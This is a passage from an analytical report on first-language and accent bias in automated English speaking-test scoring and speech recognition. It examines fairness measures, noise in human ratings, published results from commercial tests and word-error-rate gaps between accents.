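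For their three measures, though, the conflict comes partly from the decision to minimise squared error. A developer could skip the regression and use the noisier scorer's input, the human score plus noise, as the final score. The error would then be pure noise, with the same average and spread in every group and at every human score, so all three measures would be zero. But the mean squared error would rise from about 0.17 to 0.25, and some scores would fall above 4 or below 1. Moving those scores to the ends of the scale would bring back some of the underscoring of high-scoring groups.

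Loukina and colleagues left for later work a definition that is much harder to reconcile with the others. Johnson and McCaffrey describe it and its counterpart in Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023). Both use the true score, which here means an average over all possible raters. *Separation* requires people with the same true score to have the same distribution of machine scores, whatever their group. *Sufficiency* requires people with the same machine score to have the same distribution of true scores, whatever their group.

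Separation and sufficiency each seem like something a fair test should have. Candidates want separation so that nobody gets a lower score than an equally good speaker because of their first language. Universities want sufficiency so that a score of 3 predicts the same level of English whatever an applicant's first language.

The unregressed noisy score satisfies separation. In this example, we treat the human score as the true one. Most German speakers do better than 3, so those with a machine score of 3 have had bad luck more often than good, while the reverse is true of Japanese speakers with a 3. If scores vary about equally within each group, German speakers with a machine score of 3 have an average human score of about 3.1, compared with 2.7 for Japanese speakers. To make these averages equal, the scorer would have to add points for German speakers and subtract points for Japanese speakers,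 which violates separation. Except in contrived cases, no imperfect scorer can satisfy both definitions when the groups differ in average ability.

The choice between them depends on what people use the scores for. Loukina and colleagues say equal accuracy might matter most if each country uses the test separately and nobody compares scores across borders. In a high-stakes international test, they consider it unacceptable for people of equal ability to get different scores because of their first language. Johnson and McCaffrey consider both separation and sufficiency reasonable requirements for a test, but note that separation is the principle behind the usual definition of fairness in educational measurement.

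### The real engine and the noise in human scores

Which groups benefit from the baseline engine depends on whether the measure is overall or conditional. Loukina and colleagues estimated each group's gap relative to Spanish speakers, in points on the 1-to-4 scale. Overall, the engine scored German speakers 0.11 lower, relative to their human scores, than it scored Spanish speakers. But it scored German speakers 0.16 higher than Spanish speakers with the same human score. Japanese speakers had no significant overall gap, but the engine scored them 0.33 lower than Spanish speakers with the same human score.

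The conditional gaps are not enough to show that the engine favoured German speakers and penalised Japanese speakers, because the human score is not an exact measure of proficiency. Two raters' scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.66. Johnson and McCaffrey criticise the conditional method because matching people on an error-prone rating can make a fair machine look biased.

Statisticians have long known about this problem in other fields. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise in hot weather. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link between them. If the researcher can control only for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, some of the effect of temperature remains, and ice cream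 sales appear to predict deaths. This happened in 92% of 10,000 simulated summers of 120 days. A larger sample makes the false result more likely because it gives the analysis more power to detect the remaining effect.

In the speaking test, true proficiency corresponds to the temperature, and the human score to the rating of how hot it felt. A German speaker with a 3 is likely to be somewhat better than that score suggests, and a Japanese speaker with a 3 somewhat worse. An engine that measured true proficiency without regard to first language would give the German speaker a higher score, which would appear as bias in the conditional difference.

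Loukina and colleagues did not calculate how large this effect should be, but the following calculation does so from their published figures. The human score is again a true score plus random error, $H = T + E$. Let the machine's score be $S = a + bT + u$, where $u$ is everything else that affects it. Assume that neither $E$ nor $u$ has anything to do with first language. In a group with mean $\bar H_g$, the expected true score of someone with human score $H$ is

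$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid H, g] = \bar H_g + \rho_w (H - \bar H_g)$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the reliability of human scores within a group. Subtract the same expression for Spanish speakers with the same $H$, and multiply by $b$ to convert true scores into machine scores. The gap between the groups' machine scores is then

$$b\,(1-\rho_w)\,(\bar H_g - \bar H_{\text{Spanish}})$$

This gap would be zero if the human scores were perfectly reliable or the groups had the same average.

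The overall reliability of the human scores, measured as the correlation between raters, is about 0.66. The group averages imply that differences between the six languages account for 19% of the variance in human scores, which leaves a within-group reliability of (0.66 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 0.58. For a least-squares regression, $b$ is $r^2$ divided by the overall reliability, which is 0.71² / 0.66, or about 0.76. Multiplying 0.76 by (1 − 0.58) gives 0.32, so a difference of one point between two groups' average human scores should produce a conditional gap of about a third of a point, even if the machine has no language bias.

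The same assumptions predict that each overall gap equals $(b - 1)$ times the difference in average human scores. This table compares both predictions with the estimates for the baseline engine. All gaps are relative to Spanish speakers.

| First language | Difference in mean human score | Conditional gap, predicted | Conditional gap, reported | Overall gap, predicted | Overall gap, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
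| German | +0.43 | +0.14 | +0.16 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Arabic | −0.18 | −0.06 | not significant | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Korean | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.11 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Chinese | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Japanese | −0.63 | −0.20 | −0.33 | +0.15 | not significant |

Four of the five groups score close to where they would if the engine did not use first language. Noisy human scores and different averages are enough to explain the apparent advantage for German speakers and the apparent penalties for Chinese and Korean speakers. Only the Japanese speakers clearly differ from the prediction. Their machine scores are about 0.13 points lower than expected on the conditional measure and about 0.15 lower on the overall one. A scorer that did not use first language would still have a conditional difference of about 0.03 in $R^2$, about half of the 0.062 that Loukina and colleagues found.

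The result depends on the reliability estimate of 0.66. Raters double-scored only about 6% of the answers. If that share also applies to the test data, the estimate comes from roughly 400 answers, and sampling error could put the real value between about 0.60 and 0.71. At 0.60, the predicted Japanese gap would be −0.26, still smaller than the reported −0.33. A reliability of 0.54 would account for the whole gap, but its predictions for German speakers (+0.22) and Chinese speakers (−0.17) fit those groups badly.

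The calculation also assumes that machine scores rise linearly with true scores and that scores vary equally within each group. Neither assumption can hold exactly on a four-point scale, and the errors are likely to matter most for Japanese speakers, because raters gave 63% of their answers a 1 or a 2. On the 2,700 answers chosen to give each group the same mix of human scores, the gap was −0.31 for Japanese speakers and +0.20 for German speakers. Matching the human scores doesn't remove the artefact, because those scores are noisy and the groups' true scores can still differ. The German gap is somewhat larger than predicted, though, so German speakers may have had a small real advantage.

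The remaining gap for Japanese speakers could be an accent penalty, but it could also have other causes. Because the engine did not score content, a group whose answers were better in content than in fluency would lose points for reasons unrelated to accent. The raters may also have been slightly generous to Japanese speakers. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the averages alone.

The SMD, which misjudged the noisier artificial scorer, does better with the real engine. Under the assumptions above, a scorer that makes no use of first language has

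$$\text{SMD}_g \approx \left(\frac{r}{\rho} - 1\right)\bar z_{H,g}$$

where $\rho$ is the reliability of human scores over all groups. Johnson and McCaffrey derive an equivalent result and point out that the SMD vanishes when machine and human scores correlate equally well with true scores. The noisier scorer was built from the human score itself, errors included, so $\rho$ was in effect 1. For the real engine, $r/\rho$ is 0.71 / 0.66, or 1.08, and the expected SMDs are tiny: +0.06 for German speakers and −0.05 for Japanese speakers. The reported values are +0.08 and −0.26. The 0.1 threshold therefore flags the Japanese speakers and nobody else, in agreement with the corrected conditional gaps. This worked only because the engine happened to track true scores about as well as one human rater does. For a much better or much worse scorer, the same threshold could flag groups that the scorer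 treats fairly.

ETS researchers have changed their software to address some of these problems. According to *Evaluation Metrics*, in the documentation for their open-source evaluation program RSMTool, versions before 7.0 compared groups with an older form of SMD that was "very sensitive to score distributions". The program now standardizes machine and human scores separately, as in the formula used here, and reports the three newer measures. It still matches people on the observed human score, so its conditional difference has the artefact too.

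Researchers who use the conditional difference should therefore also report how well their raters agree. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) applied all three measures to essays from a French language exam and found no bias by language, gender or task in the main analysis. Small language effects appeared only among essays with weak rater agreement, where the conditional difference reached 0.11 for one model. Real bias might be more common in essays that are hard to judge, but noisy human scores could produce the same pattern.

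### Separate models, fewer features and penalties

When Loukina and colleagues trained a separate model for each first language, the overall difference between groups disappeared and the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.72. But the conditional difference more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.135, and the SMD for German speakers rose from +0.08 to +0.35.

The separate models shift uncertain predictions towards the average for the candidate's group. The German model moves them towards 3.35 and the Japanese model towards 2.29, so two people who gave identical answers could get different scores because of the first language on their registration forms. Sufficiency requires this adjustment, but it would be very hard to defend in a test that compares candidates from different countries. A single model trained to remove overall differences might do the same less visibly,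 by inferring first language from the features.

Dropping features has the opposite effect. Loukina and colleagues found that, among answers with the same human score, first language explained from less than 0.1% to 11% of a feature's variance, with a median of 3.4% across the 77 features. They removed every feature above 3% and retrained the engine on the remaining 34. The correlation with human scores fell only to 0.67, and the conditional difference halved to 0.030. The overall difference increased from 0.017 to 0.045, partly because a less accurate regression moves everyone's scores closer to the middle.

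It is less clear whether the smaller model is fairer. The SMD for Japanese speakers improved from −0.26 to −0.18, but it moved from +0.08 to −0.07 for German speakers and from +0.04 to +0.10 for Chinese speakers. A scorer this accurate should have SMDs very close to zero if it makes no use of first language.

The selection rule may be part of the reason, because it also matched people on noisy human scores. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, first language would explain about 4% of the variance in a feature that measured true scores perfectly, so the 3% rule would have removed it. None of the real features was nearly that good. The best one correlated with human scores at 0.63, so by the same reasoning first language would explain about 2.4% of its variance even without any language bias. A small real difference between groups would then have been enough for the rule to remove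 it, while a feature that measured almost nothing could easily stay.

Johnson and McCaffrey propose methods that allow for the raters' errors. One is errors-in-variables regression, which uses answers with two ratings to estimate how noisy the human scores are, then corrects the comparison between groups accordingly. They also suggest building fairness into training. The developer can require the corrected gaps to be exactly zero in the training data, or add a penalty that grows with the size of the gaps:

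$$\text{objective} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{squared gaps between groups}$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives smaller gaps but usually less accurate scores.

Johnson and McCaffrey tried the penalty on a reading test for middle-school students, with racial and ethnic groups in place of first languages. On one question, which raters marked on a four-point scale, a simple scorer based on pairs of letters favoured Asian students over American Indian and Alaska Native students by 0.22 points compared with human scoring. They traced part of this gap to letter pairs such as "tw" and "mo", from words in the question like "two" and "more". Asian students repeated those words more often, and the scorer had learned to give higher scores to answers that contained them.

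With a strong penalty, most of the gap disappeared, and the share of true-score variance that the scorer explained fell only from 0.62 to 0.60. But Johnson and McCaffrey thought 0.60 was quite low, and that it might be best to have people score this question or to look for better features.

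## Machine and human scores compared in commercial tests

The companies that sell speaking tests are well placed to check them for accent bias. They have recordings made under real test conditions, scores from trained raters and, in many cases, a record of each candidate's first language. Outsiders depend on the much smaller amount of information that the companies publish.

### The TOEFL before and after January 2026

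Until 2019, only human raters scored the TOEFL speaking section, and ETS used SpeechRater mainly for practice tests. From 1 August 2019, a human rater and SpeechRater both scored every answer, according to an ETS statement quoted by TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation website.

ETS launched a shorter TOEFL iBT on 21 January 2026. Its speaking section has 11 items and takes about eight minutes, according to ETS's *Updated TOEFL iBT Test Overview* (2025). Candidates repeat seven sentences and then answer four questions from a recorded interviewer. Each item is worth up to 5 points, so 35 of the 55 raw points come from repeating sentences.

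This could help or hurt people with unusual accents. A speech recogniser makes fewer mistakes when the likely words are specified in advance. But one of the engine's measures for these items is the number of correctly repeated words, so if it misrecognises a word the candidate said correctly, the candidate may lose credit directly.

ETS's documents do not make clear how many responses people still score. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) says that the company's AI engine scores the responses and that human ratings are used to train and oversee it. *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that raters step in when the engine lacks confidence or runs into difficulty, and that they also check a random sample. But it also says that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses. TOEFL Resources quotes another ETS document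 as saying that AI "manages most of the scoring". Sabancı University's notice for applicants, *2026 TOEFL iBT*, says that human raters and an AI engine both evaluate the responses.

*Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS* (Ren et al., 2026) concludes that the public documents do not settle the matter. The report comes from IELTS, a competing test, but readers can check this point on ETS's own pages. The most natural reading is that many answers now get only a machine score.

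Referring uncertain cases to human raters could protect speakers with rare accents if the engine's confidence in their scores is lower. It would not help a speaker who receives a wrong score with high confidence. Manna and colleagues give no figures for how often raters intervene, either overall or by first language.

Under the scoring guide, human raters judge whether the speaker is intelligible. For the top score in the interview, pronunciation must be "easily intelligible", and the guide doesn't mention accent or native speakers. Under the heading of intelligibility, the engine measures how correct the pronunciation is and how natural the rhythm and stress are. These measures need a reference for what is correct or natural, and the manual doesn't specify whose speech is used. Ren et al. also point out that raters must consider whether an interview answer is on topic and well developed,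 but the published list of the engine's features for that task has no measure of relevance to the question.

### What ETS reports about agreement and first language

Manna and colleagues compared the engine's scores with human scores on 1,521 speaking responses, each scored by two raters. The engine's scores correlated with the average of the two human scores at 0.89. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.96, far above the 0.66 in the older ETS data. One likely reason is that raters can more easily agree on whether someone repeated a sentence correctly than on the quality of a free answer.

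When human raters are this consistent, noise in their scores cannot explain most of the machine's disagreement with them. If one human score has a reliability of 0.96, the average of two has a reliability of about 0.98. The engine then accounts for 0.89² / 0.98, or about 81%, of the variance in true scores. The other 19% may or may not include differences between first-language groups.

The manual reports one result on that question, citing an internal ETS memo from 2025: the automated scoring "did not unfairly disadvantage major L1 subgroups" with large enough samples in the field test. The manual doesn't name the languages, give the size of any gap or explain what would have counted as unfair. That last omission matters because the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion, as the data on six first languages showed. The claim also leaves out speakers of less common languages, for whom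 the engine may have had the least training data. The field test had about 5,000 participants, so many languages may have been left out.

The manual describes another internal study, which looked for tasks on which men and women of similar proficiency scored differently. It flagged 10 of 189 speaking tasks (5%), compared with 11 of 1,265 tasks in the rest of the test (0.9%). Test developers reviewed the flagged tasks and found no bias in their content. But reviewing a task's content cannot rule out that the scoring of the answers caused the difference.

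Manna and colleagues also list "scores awarded to defined sub-groups of test takers do not differ" as possible evidence that scores are free of bias. This is a poor criterion for first-language bias, because first-language groups really do differ in average proficiency, as they did in the older ETS data.

ETS also needs to notice if a scorer changes after launch. Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018), in *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses*, describe how to monitor SpeechRater and human raters with charts and statistics, including comparisons by group. One of their tools is the Shewhart control chart, which comes from factory quality control. An analyst plots an average for each test date, such as the average difference between machine and human scores, and draws limits around the long-run mean:

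$$\text{limits} = \bar{d} \pm \frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the long-run mean difference, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences across people, and $n$ is the number of people on that date. A point outside the limits is very unlikely to be due to chance, so someone investigates.

A chart like this can quickly reveal that a software update has changed the scores of one group, such as Korean speakers. It is much worse at revealing a bias that was there from the start, because $\bar{d}$ already includes that bias. To find it, the analyst has to compare $\bar{d}$ with the value expected from a fair scorer, which is not always zero.

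### Groups that machines scored higher than people did

Loukina and Buzick (2017), in *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments*, found that the automated scorer SpeechRater tended to give candidates with documented or suspected impairments higher scores than human raters did. This held for both groups they studied, using answers to six TOEFL speaking questions. Candidates in the first group had documented speech or hearing impairments and had received accommodations. In the second group were candidates whose answers the raters had passed to a scoring leader because they heard signs of an impairment.

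In a smaller subsample, the recogniser also made more word errors for these groups than for a comparison group, and Loukina and Buzick think this contributed to the discrepancy. Worse recognition could lead to higher scores because a recogniser is designed to favour likely sequences of words. When the audio is unclear, it may output a plausible phrase that earns credit for grammar and vocabulary, which a human listener who understood nothing would not give.

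The study was small and exploratory, and does not establish which scores were right. If listeners could not understand a speaker, the machine's score was probably too high. But if the raters reacted to an impairment that did not affect communication, the machine's higher score may have been fairer. The same problem arises with accents, where an average difference between machine and human scores does not show which scores are right.

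In 2012, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali reported a similar pattern in essay scoring. They compared human scores with those of e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring program, on the TOEFL and on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. The scores were very similar for most groups, but e-rater gave essays from mainland China higher scores than human readers did. Proposed explanations included the length of the essays and the use of memorised passages. A long, grammatical memorised passage can do well on features such as length and error rate, while a human reader may recognise that it barely addresses the question.

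If memorisation is the cause, e-rater was rewarding a test-taking strategy that speakers of any language could learn, and the writers' first language had little to do with it. Researchers who find a gap between language groups therefore need to look at the answers before they attribute the gap to language.

### Pearson's engine and its native-speaker models

*Automatic Assessment of the Speech of Young English Learners* (Cheng, D'Antilio and colleagues, 2014), a paper by Pearson researchers, describes in detail the automated scoring of a speaking test that Arizona gives to schoolchildren who are learning English. This test is separate from PTE Academic, Pearson's test for university and visa applicants, and the technology is now old, but the paper shows how a speech scorer can use native speakers as its reference.

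The program first recognised the child's words with acoustic models trained on about 380 hours of speech, mostly from learners. It then compared the sounds with a separate model trained only on native speakers. For the test for grades 1 and 2, for example, human listeners had picked out the native speakers among the Arizona children, and Pearson added recordings of native speakers from another of its tests. For each sound, the program calculated how well the audio fitted the expected sound and how well it fitted the best match among all possible sounds:

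$$\text{pronunciation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\ell_i^{\text{expected}} - \ell_i^{\text{best}}}{d_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sounds, each $\ell$ is a log-likelihood under the native model, and $d_i$ is the length of sound $i$. If the expected sound is also the best match, the difference is about zero. If a child's vowel in *ship* is closer to the native vowel in *sheep*, the difference is negative and the measure falls. Another measure used the probability that a native speaker would have held each sound for as long as the child did.

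These are measures of accent in the strict sense, so they can fall even when every listener would understand the word. They can also fall for native speakers who grew up elsewhere and use different vowels.

However, pronunciation was only one influence on the score. Cheng and colleagues found that the best predictor of human scores was generally a measure of content, based on expected words and phrases. For almost every question, they used a small neural network, fitted to human scores, to combine the measures, so distance from native speech counted only as far as it helped predict those scores.

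The machine's total scores correlated with average human totals at between 0.88 and 0.95 in the five grade ranges, with a mean of 0.92, even though the word error rate was around 35%. A complete test had about 27 items, so many of the errors on single answers could cancel out. Errors caused by an accent would be less likely to cancel, because the speaker has the same accent on every item.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to detect tests that the machine could not score properly, so that a person could grade them. They defined these as tests on which human and machine totals differed by at least 3 points out of 14. When set to reject 6% of the good tests, the detector still missed 44% of the bad ones. They considered this too weak for real use and were working on better methods. Detectors may have improved a lot since 2014, but the result shows why a company that relies on referrals to human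 raters should publish how many bad scores its system misses.

### The case of Louise Kennedy

In 2017, Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet and native speaker of English, took PTE Academic while seeking permanent residency in Australia. She had two degrees and had worked in Australia for two years. She scored 74 out of 90 for speaking but needed 79, according to The New Daily's *Automated English test for visa applicants fails native speakers* (2017).

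The missing points mattered because Australia used a points system to select skilled migrants. Kennedy needed 60 points and had 45 without an English test, according to SBS's *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application*. A "Proficient" result added 10 points, for a total of 55, and a "Superior" result would have added 20. The immigration department replied that Irish citizens did not have to take a test for that visa. They were exempt from the basic language requirement, but Kennedy said she could not reach 60 points without a test.

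Kennedy blamed "a flaw in their computer software", but Pearson stood by its processes and offered her a retest. Pearson was one of five companies licensed to test visa applicants, according to The Irish Times' *Irish vet fails oral English test for Australian visa*.

The case shows that the test could put a fluent native speaker below the level that Australia called "Superior English", which is a good reason to doubt that everyone who missed the threshold spoke English less well than those who passed. She might have lost points because of her accent, but background noise, a poor microphone, unfamiliar tasks or random error could also explain her score. If the random error in a speaking score had a standard deviation of 3 points, someone with a true score of 80 would get 74 or less about 2% of the time. A test with many thousands of candidates would produce such results regularly, and journalists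 are much more likely to write about a native speaker who fails than about one who passes.

Retaking the test could have helped Kennedy, but a higher score would not have shown what went wrong, because practice or luck could raise it. Having several human raters score the original recording without knowing the machine's result would have been more informative. To test for bias against Irish accents, Pearson could do this for a large sample of Irish candidates and compare the results with those of native speakers from elsewhere.

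### Linguaskill and the Duolingo English Test

Cambridge uses both machine and human marking for the Linguaskill speaking test. The automatic marker estimates how reliable each score is, and answers with a low estimate go to an examiner. As with the TOEFL, fairness depends partly on which speakers' answers go to an examiner and which speakers receive inaccurate scores with high reliability estimates.

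Cambridge has released the Speak & Improve corpus, a public set of recordings that outsiders can use to build and test their own scorers. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes a version with 3,806 speakers. The corpus contains no demographic information, so outsiders cannot use it to compare first languages, and the researchers had to infer the speakers' gender from their voices. For first language, they used recordings of 2,310 people from BULATS, Cambridge's older test of business English. These recordings came with the speakers' first language, age and gender, and with scores from trained examiners. A version of the public corpus with first languages would let other researchers run the comparisons described here.

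Duolingo scores speaking automatically, without a human rating for each answer, and uses people to check test sessions for cheating. Its researchers have published comparisons between groups for an experimental pronunciation scorer. These comparisons are useful evidence about the method, but they aren't an audit of the speaking scores that universities receive.

### Why a high correlation can hide a large bias

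Companies most often defend automated scoring by pointing to its correlation with human scores. *The human–machine correlation in automated speech evaluation* (2026) combined 392 such correlations from 67 studies of spoken English by second-language learners, published between 2007 and 2024. The average was 0.654 (95% confidence interval 0.609 to 0.695), below the 0.70 that the meta-analysis treats as the minimum for an acceptable scorer. The average rose from 0.60 in studies up to 2010 to 0.68 in those from 2018 onwards.

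The correlations behind this average varied widely between kinds of study. They averaged 0.72 for a speaker's whole performance and 0.56 for single answers. The correlation was 0.78 for delivery (pronunciation and fluency together) but 0.50 for grammar and vocabulary. Correlations were also higher when the human raters agreed more with each other.

The measured agreement between machine and human scores can depend as much on which human scores are used as on the scoring engine. In 2018, Loukina, Zechner and colleagues evaluated an ETS speech scorer on two sets of answers. One contained almost 700,000 randomly sampled answers with ordinary scores from one or two raters. The other contained 16,500 answers chosen as examples, whose scores several experts had reviewed. The estimated correlation between machine and human scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 depending on the evaluation set, while the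 choice of training set made little difference.

More reliable human scores probably explain much of this difference. If the reviewed scores had no error, a fall from 0.80 to 0.64 would imply that the ordinary scores had a reliability of (0.64 / 0.80)², or 0.64, close to the 0.66 found in the other ETS data. Examples chosen to illustrate a score level may also be easier to score than typical answers, which could explain some of the difference.

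The meta-analysis tested 14 possible reasons for the differences between studies, including the speakers' age, the type of task, the algorithm and the recogniser's word error rate, but not first language. Word error rate had no significant effect on the correlation. Recognition errors could still harm a small group of speakers, because a correlation over all speakers is a poor way to detect such harm.

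A simple calculation shows how poor. Start with a scorer that has no group bias and correlates with human scores at $r$. Now suppose it subtracts $d$ standard deviations from the scores of one group, which makes up a share $p$ of the candidates and is as able as everyone else. The penalty adds variance of $p(1-p)d^2$ to the machine's scores, and this added variance has nothing to do with ability. The new correlation is

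$$r' = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2\,p(1-p)\,d^2}}$$

This table gives the result when the original correlation is 0.89, as it is for the new TOEFL. The penalties are in standard deviations of the human scores.

| Penalty | Correlation if the group is 5% of candidates | Correlation if the group is 20% of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| 0.25 | 0.889 | 0.886 |
| 0.5 | 0.886 | 0.876 |
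| 1.0 | 0.874 | 0.838 |

A penalty of half a standard deviation would be seriously unfair in a test that decides university admission. But if it affected one candidate in 20, the correlation between machine and human scores would fall only from 0.890 to 0.886. With 1,521 responses, the standard error of a correlation of 0.89 is about 0.005, so chance alone could easily produce a larger change.

Separate correlations for each language group would not reveal the penalty either. Subtracting the same amount from everyone in a group leaves the differences between their scores unchanged, so the correlation within the group stays the same.

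Overall rates of agreement can be misleading too. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* found that a language model grading TOEFL essays agreed with human scores at similar rates across first languages, from 75.6% to 79.8%. But among essays that human raters placed in the top band, agreement ranged from 51.6% for Japanese writers to 85.6% for German writers.

### Large samples without an outside standard

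Independent researchers rarely have enough speakers to measure gaps of the size that matters. Uehara had between 4 and 20 learners from each of ten places, mostly in Asia. The correlation between machine scores and human fluency ratings ranged from 0.40 for learners from Taiwan to 0.94 for learners from Thailand. But the confidence interval for Taiwan ran from −0.16 to 0.85, and Uehara rightly drew no conclusion about fairness.

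We can estimate how many speakers a study needs from the correlation between machine and human scores. If the correlation is 0.89, the difference between a person's two standardized scores has a standard deviation of about 0.47. With 20 speakers of a language, the margin of error for their average difference is about 0.21, twice the usual warning limit of 0.1. With 400 speakers, it falls to about 0.05. Testing companies can get that many speakers for many languages, but few other organizations can.

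The companies also have a commercial interest in the results. ETS researchers have still published awkward findings, including the gaps for Japanese speakers, people with speech impairments and essay writers from mainland China. Their research is more informative than the technical manual for the current test, but it covers older or experimental versions of the software, and even a careful audit of one version may not apply to the next.

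Nearly all of these comparisons use human scores as the only standard, so even with large samples they cannot reveal a bias that the machine shares with the raters.

As companies rely more on machines, they collect fewer human scores for ordinary answers. Machines refer only unusual answers to human raters, so a fair comparison needs a random sample of all answers. If speakers of one language give 2% of the answers, a random sample of 1,521 will include only about 30 of theirs. Even if every answer came from a different person, the margin of error for that group would be about 0.17 standard deviations, too wide to tell a fair scorer from one with a bias above the warning limit.

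## Speech recognition errors by accent and their effect on scores

An accent penalty can also arise before scoring, if the speech recognition software gets more words wrong for some groups of speakers than for others.

The usual measure of these mistakes is the word error rate (WER), which compares the software's transcript with a human one:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the human transcript. Kwako (2023) gives an example in *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment*. The speaker says "This is a sample response to a speaking test question", and the software transcribes this as "This is the sample response to speaking test quest shun". It replaced *a* with *the* and *question* with *quest*, dropped the second *a* and added *shun*. That makes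 four errors in ten words, or 40%.

Word error rate (WER) counts the four errors equally, but some would affect a speaking score more than others. The dropped *a* looks like a grammar mistake that the speaker didn't make, and *quest shun* replaces a relevant word with two irrelevant ones. Replacing *a* with *the* would hardly affect most scoring features. The transcript still has ten words, so measures of length and speed would barely change.

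### Error rates by accent and first language

In 2005, the best speech recognisers had error rates of 20% to 30%, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026). The best now average about 4.4%, with about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech.

These averages hide large differences between speakers. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested nine open models on Americans reading the same prompts. Every model had its highest error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Both rates are low, but the ratio between them is larger than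 in 2020. For a test score, the difference in percentage points probably matters more, because it reflects how many more wrong words reach the scorer.

In a second set of recordings, the same nine models had the highest error rates on Indian and African accents. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rates ranged only from 4.4% to 8.0% across six accent groups. Whisper-large-v3, a widely used model from OpenAI, had a word error rate of 19.0% on Indian accents, compared with 17.6% for a much smaller version of Whisper. Half of the larger model's errors were inserted words. It sometimes repeated a phrase over and over, and it transcribed advice to "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens".

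Newer recognisers have not consistently narrowed the gaps between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets.

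Those figures describe the worst-off group in each set, and some of the 16 models were built to cover many languages rather than to excel at English. With only 16 models, a trend must be strong (a rank correlation of about −0.5) to reach significance, so other gaps may have narrowed too. It is clearer that a new model can be far worse for one accent. For speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's 2023 model MMS had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model on one list of sentences.

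*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) compared five recognisers on sentences read aloud by 24 non-native speakers, four for each of six first languages, and by four Americans. It used match error rate, which is close to word error rate but cannot exceed 100%.

| First language | Average error rate over five recognisers | Best and worst recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| US English | 0.7% | 0.6% to 0.8% |
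| Hindi | 2.9% | 2.0% to 3.9% |
| Korean | 5.0% | 3.3% to 6.1% |
| Spanish | 6.2% | 4.6% to 8.5% |
| Arabic | 6.4% | 4.7% to 8.2% |
| Chinese | 7.1% | 5.3% to 8.6% |
| Vietnamese | 14.3% | 12.1% to 16.5% |

Everyone read from the same collection of sentences, so grammar and vocabulary cannot explain much of this, but differences between individual voices can. The two Vietnamese men had an average error rate of 18.1%, and the two Vietnamese women 10.5%. When 22 of the learners told a story in their own words, the differences between first languages were not significant.

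First language is also only a rough guide to accent. In *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found that error rates tended to rise with the distance between a speaker's first language and English. The exception was Fair-Speech, a set of recordings made in the United States. According to *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), several groups of non-native speakers in Fair-Speech had significantly lower error rates than average. Many of these speakers may sound American. When four listeners tried to tell the native speakers from the others, they were right 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

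### Vietnamese and Arabic speakers in US schools

Kwako examined whether such errors affect the score, using a test that seven US states give to pupils learning English. Amazon's software transcribed two of the shorter answers from each of 1,000 pupils, and Kwako transcribed the same answers by hand. The pupils had ten first languages, with 50 pupils per language in grades 2–3 and 50 in grades 9–12. Weaker speakers tend to be harder to transcribe, so Kwako adjusted the error rates for English proficiency.

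In grades 9–12, the average word error rate was 16.5%. It was 26.3% for Vietnamese speakers (95% confidence interval 21.2% to 31.8%) and 9.1% for Arabic speakers (5.9% to 12.6%). No other language group in those grades differed significantly from the average. In grades 2–3, no language group did. Microsoft's and Google's software also did worse on the older Vietnamese speakers, but the advantage for Arabic speakers was smaller.

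Part of the Vietnamese gap could come from how Kwako transcribed the speech. When a pupil's *clothing* sounded like *closing* but the context made the meaning clear, Kwako wrote *clothing*. If the software wrote *closing*, that counted as an error even though it matched the sound.

Kwako next trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict human scores from Amazon's transcripts. The full sample had 15,000 pupils. The raters had heard the recordings and BERT received only the text, so transcription errors could affect only BERT's scores. Vietnamese speakers still did no worse with BERT than with the raters, and no language group's position changed significantly. Averaged over all the languages, though, BERT very slightly widened the gaps between equally proficient pupils in grades 9–12.

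The half of the data that BERT had not trained on included about 200 Vietnamese speakers in grades 9–12. If human and machine scores correlate at about 0.9, the margin of error for the average difference between them for this group is about 0.06 standard deviations. A penalty of 0.2 standard deviations would almost certainly have shown up, but one of 0.05 could have been missed.

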